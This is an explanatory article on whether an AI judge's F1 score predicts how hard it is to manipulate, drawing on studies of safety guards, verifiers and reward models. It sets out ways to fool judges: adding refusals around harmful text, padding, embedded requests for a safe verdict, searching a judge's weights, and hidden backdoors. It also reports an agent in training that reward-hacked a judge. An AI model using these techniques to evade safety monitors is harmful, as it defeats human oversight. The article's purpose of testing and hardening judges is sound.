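# Does a high F1 score show that an AI judge is hard to manipulate?

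## What does a judge's F1 score measure, and what does robustness mean?

An AI judge is a model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict, such as a label ("harmful" or "safe"), a mark out of ten, or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges because language models produce far more text than people can read, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, critics, verifiers and reward models among the roles that judges now fill. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, and a reward model, trained on human or AI preferences, gives outputs a numerical score.

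Most developers check a judge against human labels before they rely on it, and many report the result as a single F1 score, which describes the judge's errors on ordinary outputs. In use, some of the text a judge receives comes from people or models with a stake in the verdict, who may shape the text to get the verdict they want. Whether a high F1 score is evidence that a judge will resist such text is an empirical question.

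### What judges do and how developers check them

Much of what AI judges do is score benchmarks. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark on which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, breaks 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements. Human experts took tens of hours to grade an attempt at one paper, while the AI judge does it for about $66.

Red-teamers, who deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, also use judges to decide which attempts succeed. The share of attempts that the judge counts as successful is the jailbreak success rate. A low rate suggests that the model is safe only if the judge is accurate, because a judge that misses harmful output also lowers the rate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) warns of a false sense of security for this reason.

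A judge that filters live traffic is usually called a guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that scores a response piece by piece as the model writes it, so an application can cut the response off midway. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for teams that review logged conversations.

Training is the most demanding use of a judge. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and training changes the model so that it gets more reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when such rewards contain errors. A wrong verdict in training can teach the model to produce more outputs of the same kind, while on a benchmark it affects only one result.

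To validate a judge in any of these settings, developers generally collect outputs, have people label them, and compare those labels with the judge's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful version. Its developers drew three items at random for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the grading criteria decided whether each response met each criterion, without seeing one another's decisions or the judge's. Their majority vote became the reference label. Other checks are less thorough. Eiras and colleagues note that one widely used safety judge was tested on 600 human-labelled samples, and that the number of samples for another is unknown. When a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, developers tend to report a correlation. For the legal benchmark *PLawBench* (2026),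 they chose the judge whose marks correlated most strongly with those of three legal experts.

A test set like this is clean, in the sense that nobody has altered the outputs in it to influence the judge.

### Counting a judge's errors

For a safety judge, this section treats "harmful" as the positive class. Each output then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a harmful output that the judge flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful output that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a safe output that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe output that it passes. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts. The table gives them for two invented judges, each tested on the same 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs.

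| Measure | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | | 46 | 49 |
| False negatives | | 4 | 1 |
| False positives | | 4 | 7 |
| True negatives | | 46 | 43 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.92 | 0.875 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.920 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
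| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall can only partly make up for poor precision. For example, a judge that flags every output has recall 1 and precision 0.5 on this test set, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

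Judges A and B are equally good by F1 and by accuracy, but most users would prefer one to the other. Someone guarding a model against giving weapons instructions would prefer B, which misses one harmful output in 50, while A misses four. A review team whose traffic is nearly all harmless would prefer A, which would wrongly flag 800 out of 10,000 safe outputs, compared with 1,400 for B. A red team that only needs to know how many outputs are harmful would also do better with A. It flags 50, which is the correct total because its number of false alarms happens to equal its number of misses, while B flags 56.

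For a verifier, the positive class is usually "correct", so false positives become the more dangerous error. A false negative withholds the reward from a right answer, while a false positive rewards a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi find that false positives a model can learn to trigger are the errors most likely to wreck its training. If we treat the two judges as verifiers, A is again the safer one.

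### What F1 leaves out

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. Judge A would still score 0.92 if the only safe outputs in its test set were the four it wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 100 percent. It would also score 0.92 with the same four false positives among 50,000 safe outputs. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces the measure to document search, where there are so many irrelevant documents that nobody cares to count them. He also reports the defence that, when the make-up of a test set is fixed, each lost true negative becomes a false positive, so F1 does react to true negatives indirectly. This defence is fair when two judges are scored on the same test set, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the score.

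F1 also depends on which class the developers call positive. With "safe" as the positive class, A still scores 0.92 but B drops to 0.915, so their order reverses. Some developers therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The clinical benchmark used macro-F1 because met criteria were rarer than unmet ones.

The mix of the test set matters more than either of these. Write *p* for the share of harmful outputs, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

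F1 = 2*rp* / (*p*(1 + *r*) + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This rearranges the formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). When *p* is small, the false positive rate term dominates the denominator, so F1 falls even though the judge has not changed. In the next table, the error rates of Judges A and B stay fixed and only the share of harmful items varies. Two columns use the shares that Lenin and colleagues list for real test sets, 16.7 percent for WildGuardTest and 57.4 percent for BeaverTails.

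| Harmful share | 1% | 16.7% | 50% | 57.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of Judge A | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| F1 of Judge B | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Which judge looks better depends on the test set, and on traffic that is 99 percent harmless, neither looks fit to deploy. Lenin and colleagues report a real example. Their English guard has an F1 of 83.6 percent and their multilingual guard 83.1 percent. Yet the English guard misses 19.5 percent of harmful responses and flags 14.3 percent of safe ones, while the multilingual guard misses 7.5 percent and flags 6.1 percent. The multilingual guard has less than half the error rate of either kind but a slightly lower F1, chiefly because only 16.6 percent of the responses in its test set are harmful, against nearly half for the English guard. If its test set were evenly split, the same error rates would give it an F1 of about 93 percent.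 Most of the multilingual guard's errors are false alarms (1,482, against 360 misses), while most of the English guard's are misses.

Many judges compute a score internally and flag whatever lies above a threshold. F1 describes such a judge at only one threshold, so it doesn't show how the judge performs at others. On user requests, Ovalle and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of 88.8 percent, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 88.5 percent. When the researchers raised each model's threshold until it flagged at most 5 percent of safe requests, their classifier still caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek caught 46.6 percent. DeepSeek's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removed many correct flags along with the false alarms.

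Balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the positive class and recall on the negative class, is a better single number than F1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* because it does not change with the proportion of positives in the test set. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the goal was to find the judge that best ranked a group of models by how often they misbehaved. Picking by balanced accuracy found that judge 75 percent of the time, and picking by F1 found it 62 percent of the time. But balanced accuracy gives Judges A and B the same score, 0.92. Any single number has to weigh misses against false alarms, and the users above do not agree on the weights.

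F1 is still useful. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, presents it as a "reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", and it does separate good judges from poor ones when they are tested on the same reasonably balanced set. A judge's score also needs to be compared with human performance. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, a grader tested on 29,511 physician-labelled judgements had a macro-F1 of only 0.698, but physicians scored lower against one another, at 0.672.

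### What it means for a judge to be robust

F1 is calculated over a test set, so a judge's blind spot barely lowers its score if the set contains few outputs that fall into it. Lenin and colleagues encountered this problem when choosing a rule for when their guard should flag an answer. Rules that waited for a long run of suspicious text scored well but could never flag a harmful answer of a few words. That failure was "invisible in aggregate F1" because few test sets contain such answers, but an attacker can supply as many as they like.

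Robustness is how far a judge's verdicts stay correct when somebody or something changes the outputs it judges in ways that should not matter. Researchers who study judges tend to treat robustness as separate from agreement with human labels. Gu and colleagues include both in their definition of a reliable judge, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses different measures and experiments for each.

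A label-preserving manipulation is a change to an output that may change the judge's verdict but leaves the correct label the same. If a rewrite removes the dangerous steps from a harmful answer, the judge should change its verdict, so the new verdict is not evidence of weakness. Experimenters therefore have to show that the correct label stayed the same. Eiras and colleagues had people relabel the altered outputs without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones 99 to 100 percent of the time. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the developers started from known correct solutions and made changes whose effect on correctness they knew in advance. Some changes were harmless, and others made the solution incorrect. This design also catches judges that fail to change their verdict when they should.

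The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that a manipulation turns into wrong ones. F1 under attack is F1 recomputed on the same items after the manipulation. If someone manipulated the 50 harmful outputs from the example but not the safe ones, Judge A might pass 23 of the 46 it had caught, and Judge B might pass 5 of its 49. A's flip rate on harmful outputs would then be 50 percent and its F1 would fall to 0.60, while B's flip rate would be 10 percent and its F1 would fall to 0.87. The clean counts in the first table would be the same if the two flip rates were swapped.

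Both measures can mislead. A's flip rate halves to 25 percent if the denominator includes the untouched safe outputs, so the figure means little unless the denominator is stated. F1 under attack combines the new errors with those the judge was already making. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since the judge that flags everything has a flip rate of zero because no manipulation can change its verdict.

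### Three levels of pressure

A judge's robustness depends on how strong the pressure on it is. The mildest pressure is a change in style that is not meant to influence the judge, such as when a new model writes in lists where the old one wrote paragraphs, or a user asks for the answer as a story. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the outputs developers used to validate the judge and those it evaluates in use. Eiras and colleagues simulate it by having a language model rewrite outputs in other styles.

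A fixed list of manipulations is a stronger test because each item is designed to change the judge's verdict. The experimenter applies the same list to every judge, which makes the judges easy to compare. Eiras and colleagues, for example, tested four safety judges with three kinds of alteration. But the list isn't tailored to the judge being tested, so a judge may pass because the list omits its particular weakness.

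In an adaptive attack, someone searches for a manipulation that works on one particular judge. An attacker who has the judge's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate how each small edit would change the score and choose the most promising edits. An attacker without the weights can still submit variants and keep those that score better. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) assumes that a verifier's attacker has no access to the source code and gets only repeated feedback as rewards.

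Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback at every step, so it can act as an unplanned adaptive attack. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The *Gaia2* developers saw an agent in training learn to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that training shifts the outputs toward the region where the verifier is wrong, so the verifier's calibration at release no longer holds.

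These levels are partly nested. If an output counts as flipped when at least one permitted manipulation flips it, the flip rate cannot fall as more manipulations are permitted. An adaptive attacker who may also use the fixed list will therefore flip at least as many outputs as the list alone. A low flip rate under weak attacks does not limit how high the rate could be under stronger ones. If a search finds no successful manipulation, a different search or a larger budget may still find one.

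### What "predicts" could mean

The claim that a high F1 score predicts robustness can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The claim may be meant as a guarantee that any judge whose clean F1 exceeds some level, say 0.9, has a flip rate below some limit under a stated kind of pressure. A developer who publishes one validation figure and then deploys the judge against adversaries implicitly relies on this guarantee. A single judge with an F1 above that level and a flip rate above the limit would refute it.

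The claim may mean that, of two judges, the one with the higher F1 score is also harder to manipulate. Anyone who picks a judge from the top of a leaderboard and expects it to resist attack is assuming this ranking holds. It can hold even if a high F1 score doesn't guarantee robustness, since the best of a group of fragile judges may still be fragile. A test of the ranking has to use the same clean test set and the same manipulations for every judge. Otherwise, differences in the mix of test examples may alone determine the order.

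Or it may mean that, across many judges, higher F1 correlates with lower flip rates. This is the weakest of the claims and the hardest to refute, because it allows for many exceptions. It also takes the most judges to establish, since four or five could show the pattern by chance. If it held, we could expect judges with higher F1 to be somewhat more robust as a group, but the buyer of a particular judge would still have reason to test it with attacks before trusting it.

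## Why can two judges with the same F1 differ so much under manipulation?

A judge's F1 score depends only on its verdicts on the test outputs, so two judges that give the same verdict on every test output can still disagree on any other output.

### A judge with a hidden blind spot

Suppose we copy a judge but make the copy answer "safe" whenever an output contains a particular string that appears nowhere in the test set, such as a random run of forty letters. The two judges give the same verdicts on the clean test set, so they have the same F1. But someone who knows the string can add it to harmful outputs, and the copy will pass every one, even though the outputs are as harmful as before. The copy then has no true positives, so its F1 under attack is zero, while the original judge's F1 may hardly change.

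This argument holds however high the clean F1 is, so even a score of 1.0 doesn't guarantee robustness. A judge's average performance on one set of outputs doesn't limit how badly it can do on another. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because it will always leave out some strings.

A test can miss accidental blind spots, like the short harmful answers in the previous section, just because they are rare. If a judge fails on one ordinary output in a thousand, a random test set of 600 outputs has a 55 percent chance of containing none that it fails on.

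In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger result. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm can add a hidden check to any classifier, using a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm can then use the key to reverse the verdict on any application by changing the application very slightly. Someone who lacks the key and can't look inside the model cannot feasibly find, by testing, even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the honest one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

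This also limits what a robustness test can establish. A classifier can fail on a slightly altered version of every input and still be indistinguishable, by any efficient test, from a perfectly robust one. Hiding a flaw this well requires tampering with the model's weights or with the randomness used in training. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of doctored training data cannot do it.

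### How far F1 can fall

Clean scores do limit what happens when a manipulation hides harmful outputs and has no other effect. Let *r* be the flip rate on true positives. Each flip turns a true positive into a false negative and leaves the false positives alone:

TP′ = TP(1 − *r*), FN′ = FN + *r*TP, FP′ = FP.

Putting these counts into the F1 formula gives

F1′ = 2TP(1 − *r*) / (2TP + FP + FN − *r*TP).

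Judge A from the previous section has 46 true positives, 4 false negatives and 4 false positives. Its F1 under attack is about 0.90 if *r* is 0.03 and about 0.29 if *r* is 0.80.

Dividing the top and bottom by the clean denominator leaves a formula with only two inputs, the clean F1, written *F*, and the flip rate:

F1′ = *F*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rF*/2).

The table applies it to two judges.

| Flip rate on true positives | 0% | 3% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
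|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 under attack, clean F1 of 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0 |
| F1 under attack, clean F1 of 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |

Manipulation here can only lower a judge's F1 from its clean score, and the flip rate determines how far it falls. The judge with the higher clean score stays ahead only if the two flip rates are similar. At a flip rate of 22 percent, the judge with a clean F1 of 0.92 drops to 0.80. When clean scores are closer, a much lower flip rate can erase the lead. A judge at 0.92 loses its lead over an unmanipulated judge at 0.90 once about 4 percent of its true positives flip. Developers often pick a judge from a leaderboard based on a two-point difference.

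The ceiling no longer applies when a manipulation also corrects some of the judge's mistakes. Eiras and colleagues appended long harmless passages to 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs. The safety judge ShieldGemma had missed 25 of the harmful outputs and now missed only 14, so its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.80. LLaMA Guard missed four harmful outputs instead of two, but its false alarms fell from six to three, so its F1 also rose, from 0.92 to 0.93. Anyone who looked only at F1 would have concluded that the manipulation did no harm.

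According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), if a perturbation reverses more than half of the verdicts, a more accurate model does worse on the perturbed inputs than a less accurate one, because it has more right verdicts to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Suppose a manipulation reverses 70 percent of both right and wrong verdicts. A judge with 90 percent accuracy then falls to 34 percent, while one with 70 percent accuracy falls to 42 percent.

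Verifiers need a different calculation because manipulation usually aims to get a wrong answer accepted. Flips turn true negatives into false positives, so FP′ = FP + *r*TN, and leave true positives unchanged. If Judge A were a verifier and a manipulation got every wrong answer past it, its false positive rate would rise from 8 to 100 percent. Its F1 would still be 0.63, because it would still accept 46 of the 50 right answers. The false positive rate is therefore a better measure of a verifier's vulnerability to manipulation than F1, even when F1 is measured under attack.

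### Shortcuts that a clean test cannot reveal

Most judges contain no deliberate backdoor, so the construction matters in practice only if ordinary training leaves similar gaps. There is good evidence that it does.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position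 and white-pixel count all give the right answers on a test set from the same source as the training data, so such a test cannot show which one the network uses.

A safety judge might rely on apologies in the way that other judges rely on position. Models usually say sorry when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies are common in safe outputs and rare in harmful ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, consider a hypothetical test set in which 80 percent of the safe outputs contain an apology. A judge that had only learned to spot apologies would agree with the human labels most of the time, and that agreement would not distinguish it from a judge that recognised harm. Yet developers mainly measure agreement with human ratings, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

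Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 general-purpose models which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Most of the models preferred the apologetic version, by as much as 98 percent, but one, Command R, strongly preferred the version without the apology. A manipulation that works on one judge can therefore backfire on another.

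Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced a shortcut of this kind to training data. Developers of safety judges often collect safe examples from models trained to refuse harmful requests, and harmful examples from models without that training. In the resulting data, refusals are almost always labelled safe. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, has 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In another set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A judge trained on such data is unlikely to learn that a response can open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

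The researchers tested this by adding a refusal to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, had a clean F1 of 75.9 percent. A Nemotron guard, whose training data included a wider variety of safe responses, had 74.0 percent. At least one of three refusals flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.7 percent of all harmful responses, against 5.6 percent for the Nemotron guard. Among only the harmful responses that each judge had originally caught, the flip rates are about 56 and 8 percent. If false positives stay constant, the formula above puts F1 under attack at about 42 percent for WildGuard and 70 percent for the Nemotron guard.

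Two further results suggest that the refusal itself caused WildGuard's flips. Neutral sentences in the same position flipped its verdicts on fewer than 1 percent of the harmful responses, and more complete refusals flipped more verdicts. For the Nemotron guard, neutral sentences flipped nearly as many verdicts as refusals did, so its few flips probably have little to do with refusing. Feng and colleagues also switched off the parts of WildGuard that they had linked to the shortcut. Flips fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent, while clean F1 barely changed, going from 75.9 to 76.3 percent.

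Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that opening a response with a refusal flipped 39 to 88 percent of the true positives from three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The same change flipped only 0.4 percent of the true positives from a classifier trained for the task.

### Length, instructions, margins and reasoning

Surface cues can change a judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. At least four other kinds of manipulation can do the same, and clean test sets tend to miss them for different reasons.

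The simplest reason is output length. A judge gives one verdict on a whole output, so a lot of harmless text can outweigh a short harmful passage. Eiras and colleagues appended varying amounts of harmless text to outputs scored by the HarmBench classifier, a widely used safety judge. As the text grew, the share of harmful outputs the classifier missed rose from 12 to 94 percent, and its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.11. In their main experiment, which used one fixed passage, the miss rate only doubled to 24 percent, and F1 changed by just 0.01 because false alarms also fell. A test of F1 at that length alone would have made the classifier look almost unaffected.

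Truncation has a similar effect. Some evaluation programs cut long outputs before the judge receives them. Gao's program kept only the first 512 tokens, or word fragments, of each output. Harmful text after the cut can't affect the verdict, however good the judge is. A clean test set would expose the problem only if it included long outputs whose harmful text came after the cut.

A judge built on a language model also receives its instructions and the output under review as one stretch of text. It learns which part to obey only through training, so a request in the output for a favourable verdict may work as an instruction. When Eiras and colleagues tried this on four dedicated safety judges, the miss rate rose by at most two percentage points. But the same request succeeded against a recent general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters. A likely explanation is that models trained to follow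 all kinds of instructions are more exposed than models trained only to return a label. Ordinary outputs rarely contain text addressed to the judge, so clean F1 does not measure this weakness.

Many judges compute an internal score for "yes" and another for "no", then return the answer with the higher score. The gap between the two scores is the verdict's margin. F1 counts a narrow win and a wide one the same, although the narrow one is easier to reverse. But a wide margin is not enough for robustness, which also depends on how steeply the scores change as the input changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a condition involving both in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Suppose the right answer leads by more than 2 points, and no change to the input below a certain size can move either score by more than 1. Then no such change can flip the verdict, since the leader loses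 at most 1 point and its rival gains at most 1. If the scores can move by 10 points, the same lead does not guarantee this.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on images show that two networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly under attack. They trained the same kind of network by two methods on a subset of the ImageNet photographs. On unaltered images, the first network's accuracy was 93.5 percent and the second's was 93.4 percent. When an attacker could make tiny changes to each pixel, the first network's accuracy fell to 7.9 percent and the second's to 52.6 percent. The first network's scores also changed almost seven times as steeply as the second's in response to changes in the image.

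Gao found the same gap between confidence and robustness in a judge. The dedicated classifier that had resisted opening refusals was confident in its verdicts on 30 harmful outputs. Gao then used the classifier's weights to search for added text that would shrink the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores. The added text flipped 21 of the 30 verdicts, even though the harmful text remained in place. The probability a judge assigns to its verdict therefore can't replace a robustness test, because it applies to the original output and doesn't measure how easily the verdict changes when that output is altered slightly.

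Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which gives a manipulation another step to influence. Each sentence of the reasoning depends on the output under review and on the sentences before it, so if an early sentence contains a false premise, the verdict may follow logically from it. Feng and colleagues found responses for which GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons in writing, kept its correct verdict after one refusal was inserted, but generated reasoning in favor of "unharmful" after a differently worded one was inserted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers that write out reasoning were easy to exploit, while those that return only a verdict were notably more robust.

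Reasoning alone does not make a judge hard to manipulate, though. The larger GuardReasoner had a clean F1 of 79.3 percent, higher than WildGuard's, but inserted refusals flipped about 21 percent of its true positives. A smaller Nemotron guard trained on written reasoning lost only about 8 percent of its true positives. Unlike the Nemotron guard's training data, GuardReasoner's had the lopsided labels described above, so the data may matter more than the reasoning in this comparison.

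### Same training, different weaknesses

Two judges trained in the same way often have different weaknesses, so training data alone doesn't determine them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

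Underspecification differs from a structural failure, where the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution and the most accurate model must use it. One example of a structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that was not in the rest of the image, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. When training is underspecified, a model without the shortcut could score just as well, but nothing in the training process favours that model.

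The researchers can calculate how large the differences can be in a simplified neural network, where the first layer is random and fixed and training adjusts only the second. Two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same error on ordinary data. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. An adaptive attack on a judge is similar, which explains why a manipulation found against one judge may fail against another with the same score.

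The researchers then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On unaltered images, average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large as on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered ones, because those scores were so close together. A developer choosing between two judges with the same F1 has the same problem.

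Reward models behave in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, again varying only the seeds. For the middle size on a summarisation task, accuracy on held-out data averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The researchers then had one reward model choose the best of several candidate outputs and the others score its choice. Reward models that had started from a different pretraining run, the initial training on general text, rated the chosen outputs significantly lower. On two of the tasks, two such models chose different outputs from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. These differences persisted in larger models.

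Low ratings from other reward models show that part of the chosen output's high score came from quirks of one model, though they don't prove that the output was bad. An attacker, or a model in training, can exploit those quirks. A robustness result for one judge may therefore not hold for a retrained copy, even if the copy has the same F1 and training data.

### Does accuracy work against robustness?

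Some researchers argue that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict rather than merely vary independently, so that a judge with a very high clean score would be more fragile because of that accuracy.

The best-known version is a simple two-class task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each example has one strong feature, which points to the right class 95 percent of the time and which small changes cannot reverse. It also has many weak features that each lean only slightly toward the right class, but their average is correct more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature a little can make all the weak features lean toward the wrong class at once.

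Suppose a classifier has 99 percent clean accuracy and the strong feature is misleading in 5 percent of examples. Since the classifier errs on at most 1 percent of all examples, it must get at least four-fifths of the misleading cases right, which requires relying on the weak features over the strong one. The attacker takes the other 95 percent of examples, where the strong feature is correct, and reverses their weak features. Each of them now looks like a misleading case from the opposite class, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of them wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent.

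In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). At 96 percent clean accuracy, the limit is 76 percent. A classifier that ignores the weak features is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack, so in this task, gaining the last four points of clean accuracy removes nearly all of the robustness. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more generally that high accuracy on a fixed distribution often relies on shortcuts, and that methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy.

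Yang and colleagues object that the result depends on how the classes are arranged. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the two classes overlap, so some examples from different classes are almost identical. Yang and colleagues found no such overlap in four standard image datasets, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attackers in standard experiments can move an image by at most 0.031. When classes are this well separated, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of that size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to such tasks.

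Experiments by Yang and colleagues still show a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. On a subset of ImageNet, the most robust networks were about 91 percent accurate on unaltered images, compared with 93.5 percent for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to current training methods, which generalise poorly from training images to new ones. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, recovered some accuracy on both unaltered and manipulated images. Their theorem proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it.

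Neither result transfers directly to judges, because both measure manipulations by the size of small numerical changes. Adding a paragraph of padding changes a text a lot but may not change its correct label. The logic of the objection still applies, though. Because a label-preserving manipulation doesn't change the right answer, a judge that relied on content alone could be both accurate and robust. The two goals conflict only where the content leaves the label uncertain and a cue such as an apology helps the judge guess. For the refusal shortcut, robustness seems to require little loss of F1. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the shortcut in seven guards, average clean F1 on their main test set fell by 0.3 percentage points.

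## What happened when safety judges were scored clean and then attacked?

Eiras et al. and Gao both scored safety judges on unaltered outputs and then attacked them, and their results seem to contradict each other. Eiras et al. found that the judge with the best clean F1 failed completely under two of three manipulations. Gao found that judges with higher clean F1 always had lower flip rates. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from which judges each study compared.

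### Four safety classifiers on 100 outputs

Eiras and colleagues tested four models trained to recognise harm: WildGuard, LLaMA Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the HarmBench classifier. They randomly drew 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs from a public set of 300, each labelled by majority vote of three annotators.

They left the original text of these outputs in place and added a request for a safe verdict, a long refusal at the end, or refusals at both the start and the end. They also used the versions described earlier, restyled as bullet points, news or stories. The table gives each judge's F1, with the share of harmful outputs it missed in brackets.

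| Judge | Clean | Request for a safe verdict | Refusal after | Refusals before and after | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.93 (2%) | 0.93 (2%) | 0.00 (100%) | 0.00 (100%) | 0.91 (12%) |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.92 (4%) | 0.91 (6%) | 0.93 (8%) | 0.82 (28%) | 0.91 (2%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 (12%) | 0.87 (12%) | 0.83 (24%) | 0.86 (12%) | 0.72 (36%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.63 (50%) | 0.63 (50%) | 0.80 (28%) | 0.18 (90%) | 0.45 (70%) |

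WildGuard had the best clean score, but it called all 100 outputs safe when either kind of refusal text was added. It had previously caught 49 of the 50 harmful outputs, so all 49 of those verdicts flipped. This result alone refutes the claim that a clean F1 above 0.9 guarantees resistance to manipulation. The sample is small, but chance probably doesn't explain the result. If WildGuard could still catch one in ten harmful outputs altered this way, it would miss all 50 only about once in 200 tries. Each manipulation used a single text, though, so the result applies to those particular refusals, and other wording might be less effective.

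On the clean outputs, LLaMA Guard 3 made eight errors and WildGuard made seven. When the outputs had refusals on both sides, LLaMA Guard 3 missed 14 harmful outputs instead of two, and its F1 fell to 0.82. That is a serious drop, but WildGuard's F1 was zero on the same outputs. A developer choosing between the two on clean F1 would have been relying on a difference of one verdict in a hundred.

The HarmBench classifier made 17 errors on the clean outputs, 11 of them from flagging safe outputs, of which there were 50. Its F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 under all three manipulations. When the researchers added refusals on both sides of the output, it had the highest F1 of the four judges, and the judge with the highest clean score had the lowest. But it failed the length test described earlier, so its steady scores in the table depend on how much text the researchers added.

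ShieldGemma's F1 rose when the researchers added a refusal after the output, but refusals on both sides cut it from 0.63 to 0.18. The two manipulations differ only in the opening refusal, which raised ShieldGemma's misses from 14 to 45 but lowered the HarmBench classifier's misses from 12 to 6. An opening refusal can evidently make one judge miss more harmful text without having the same effect on another.

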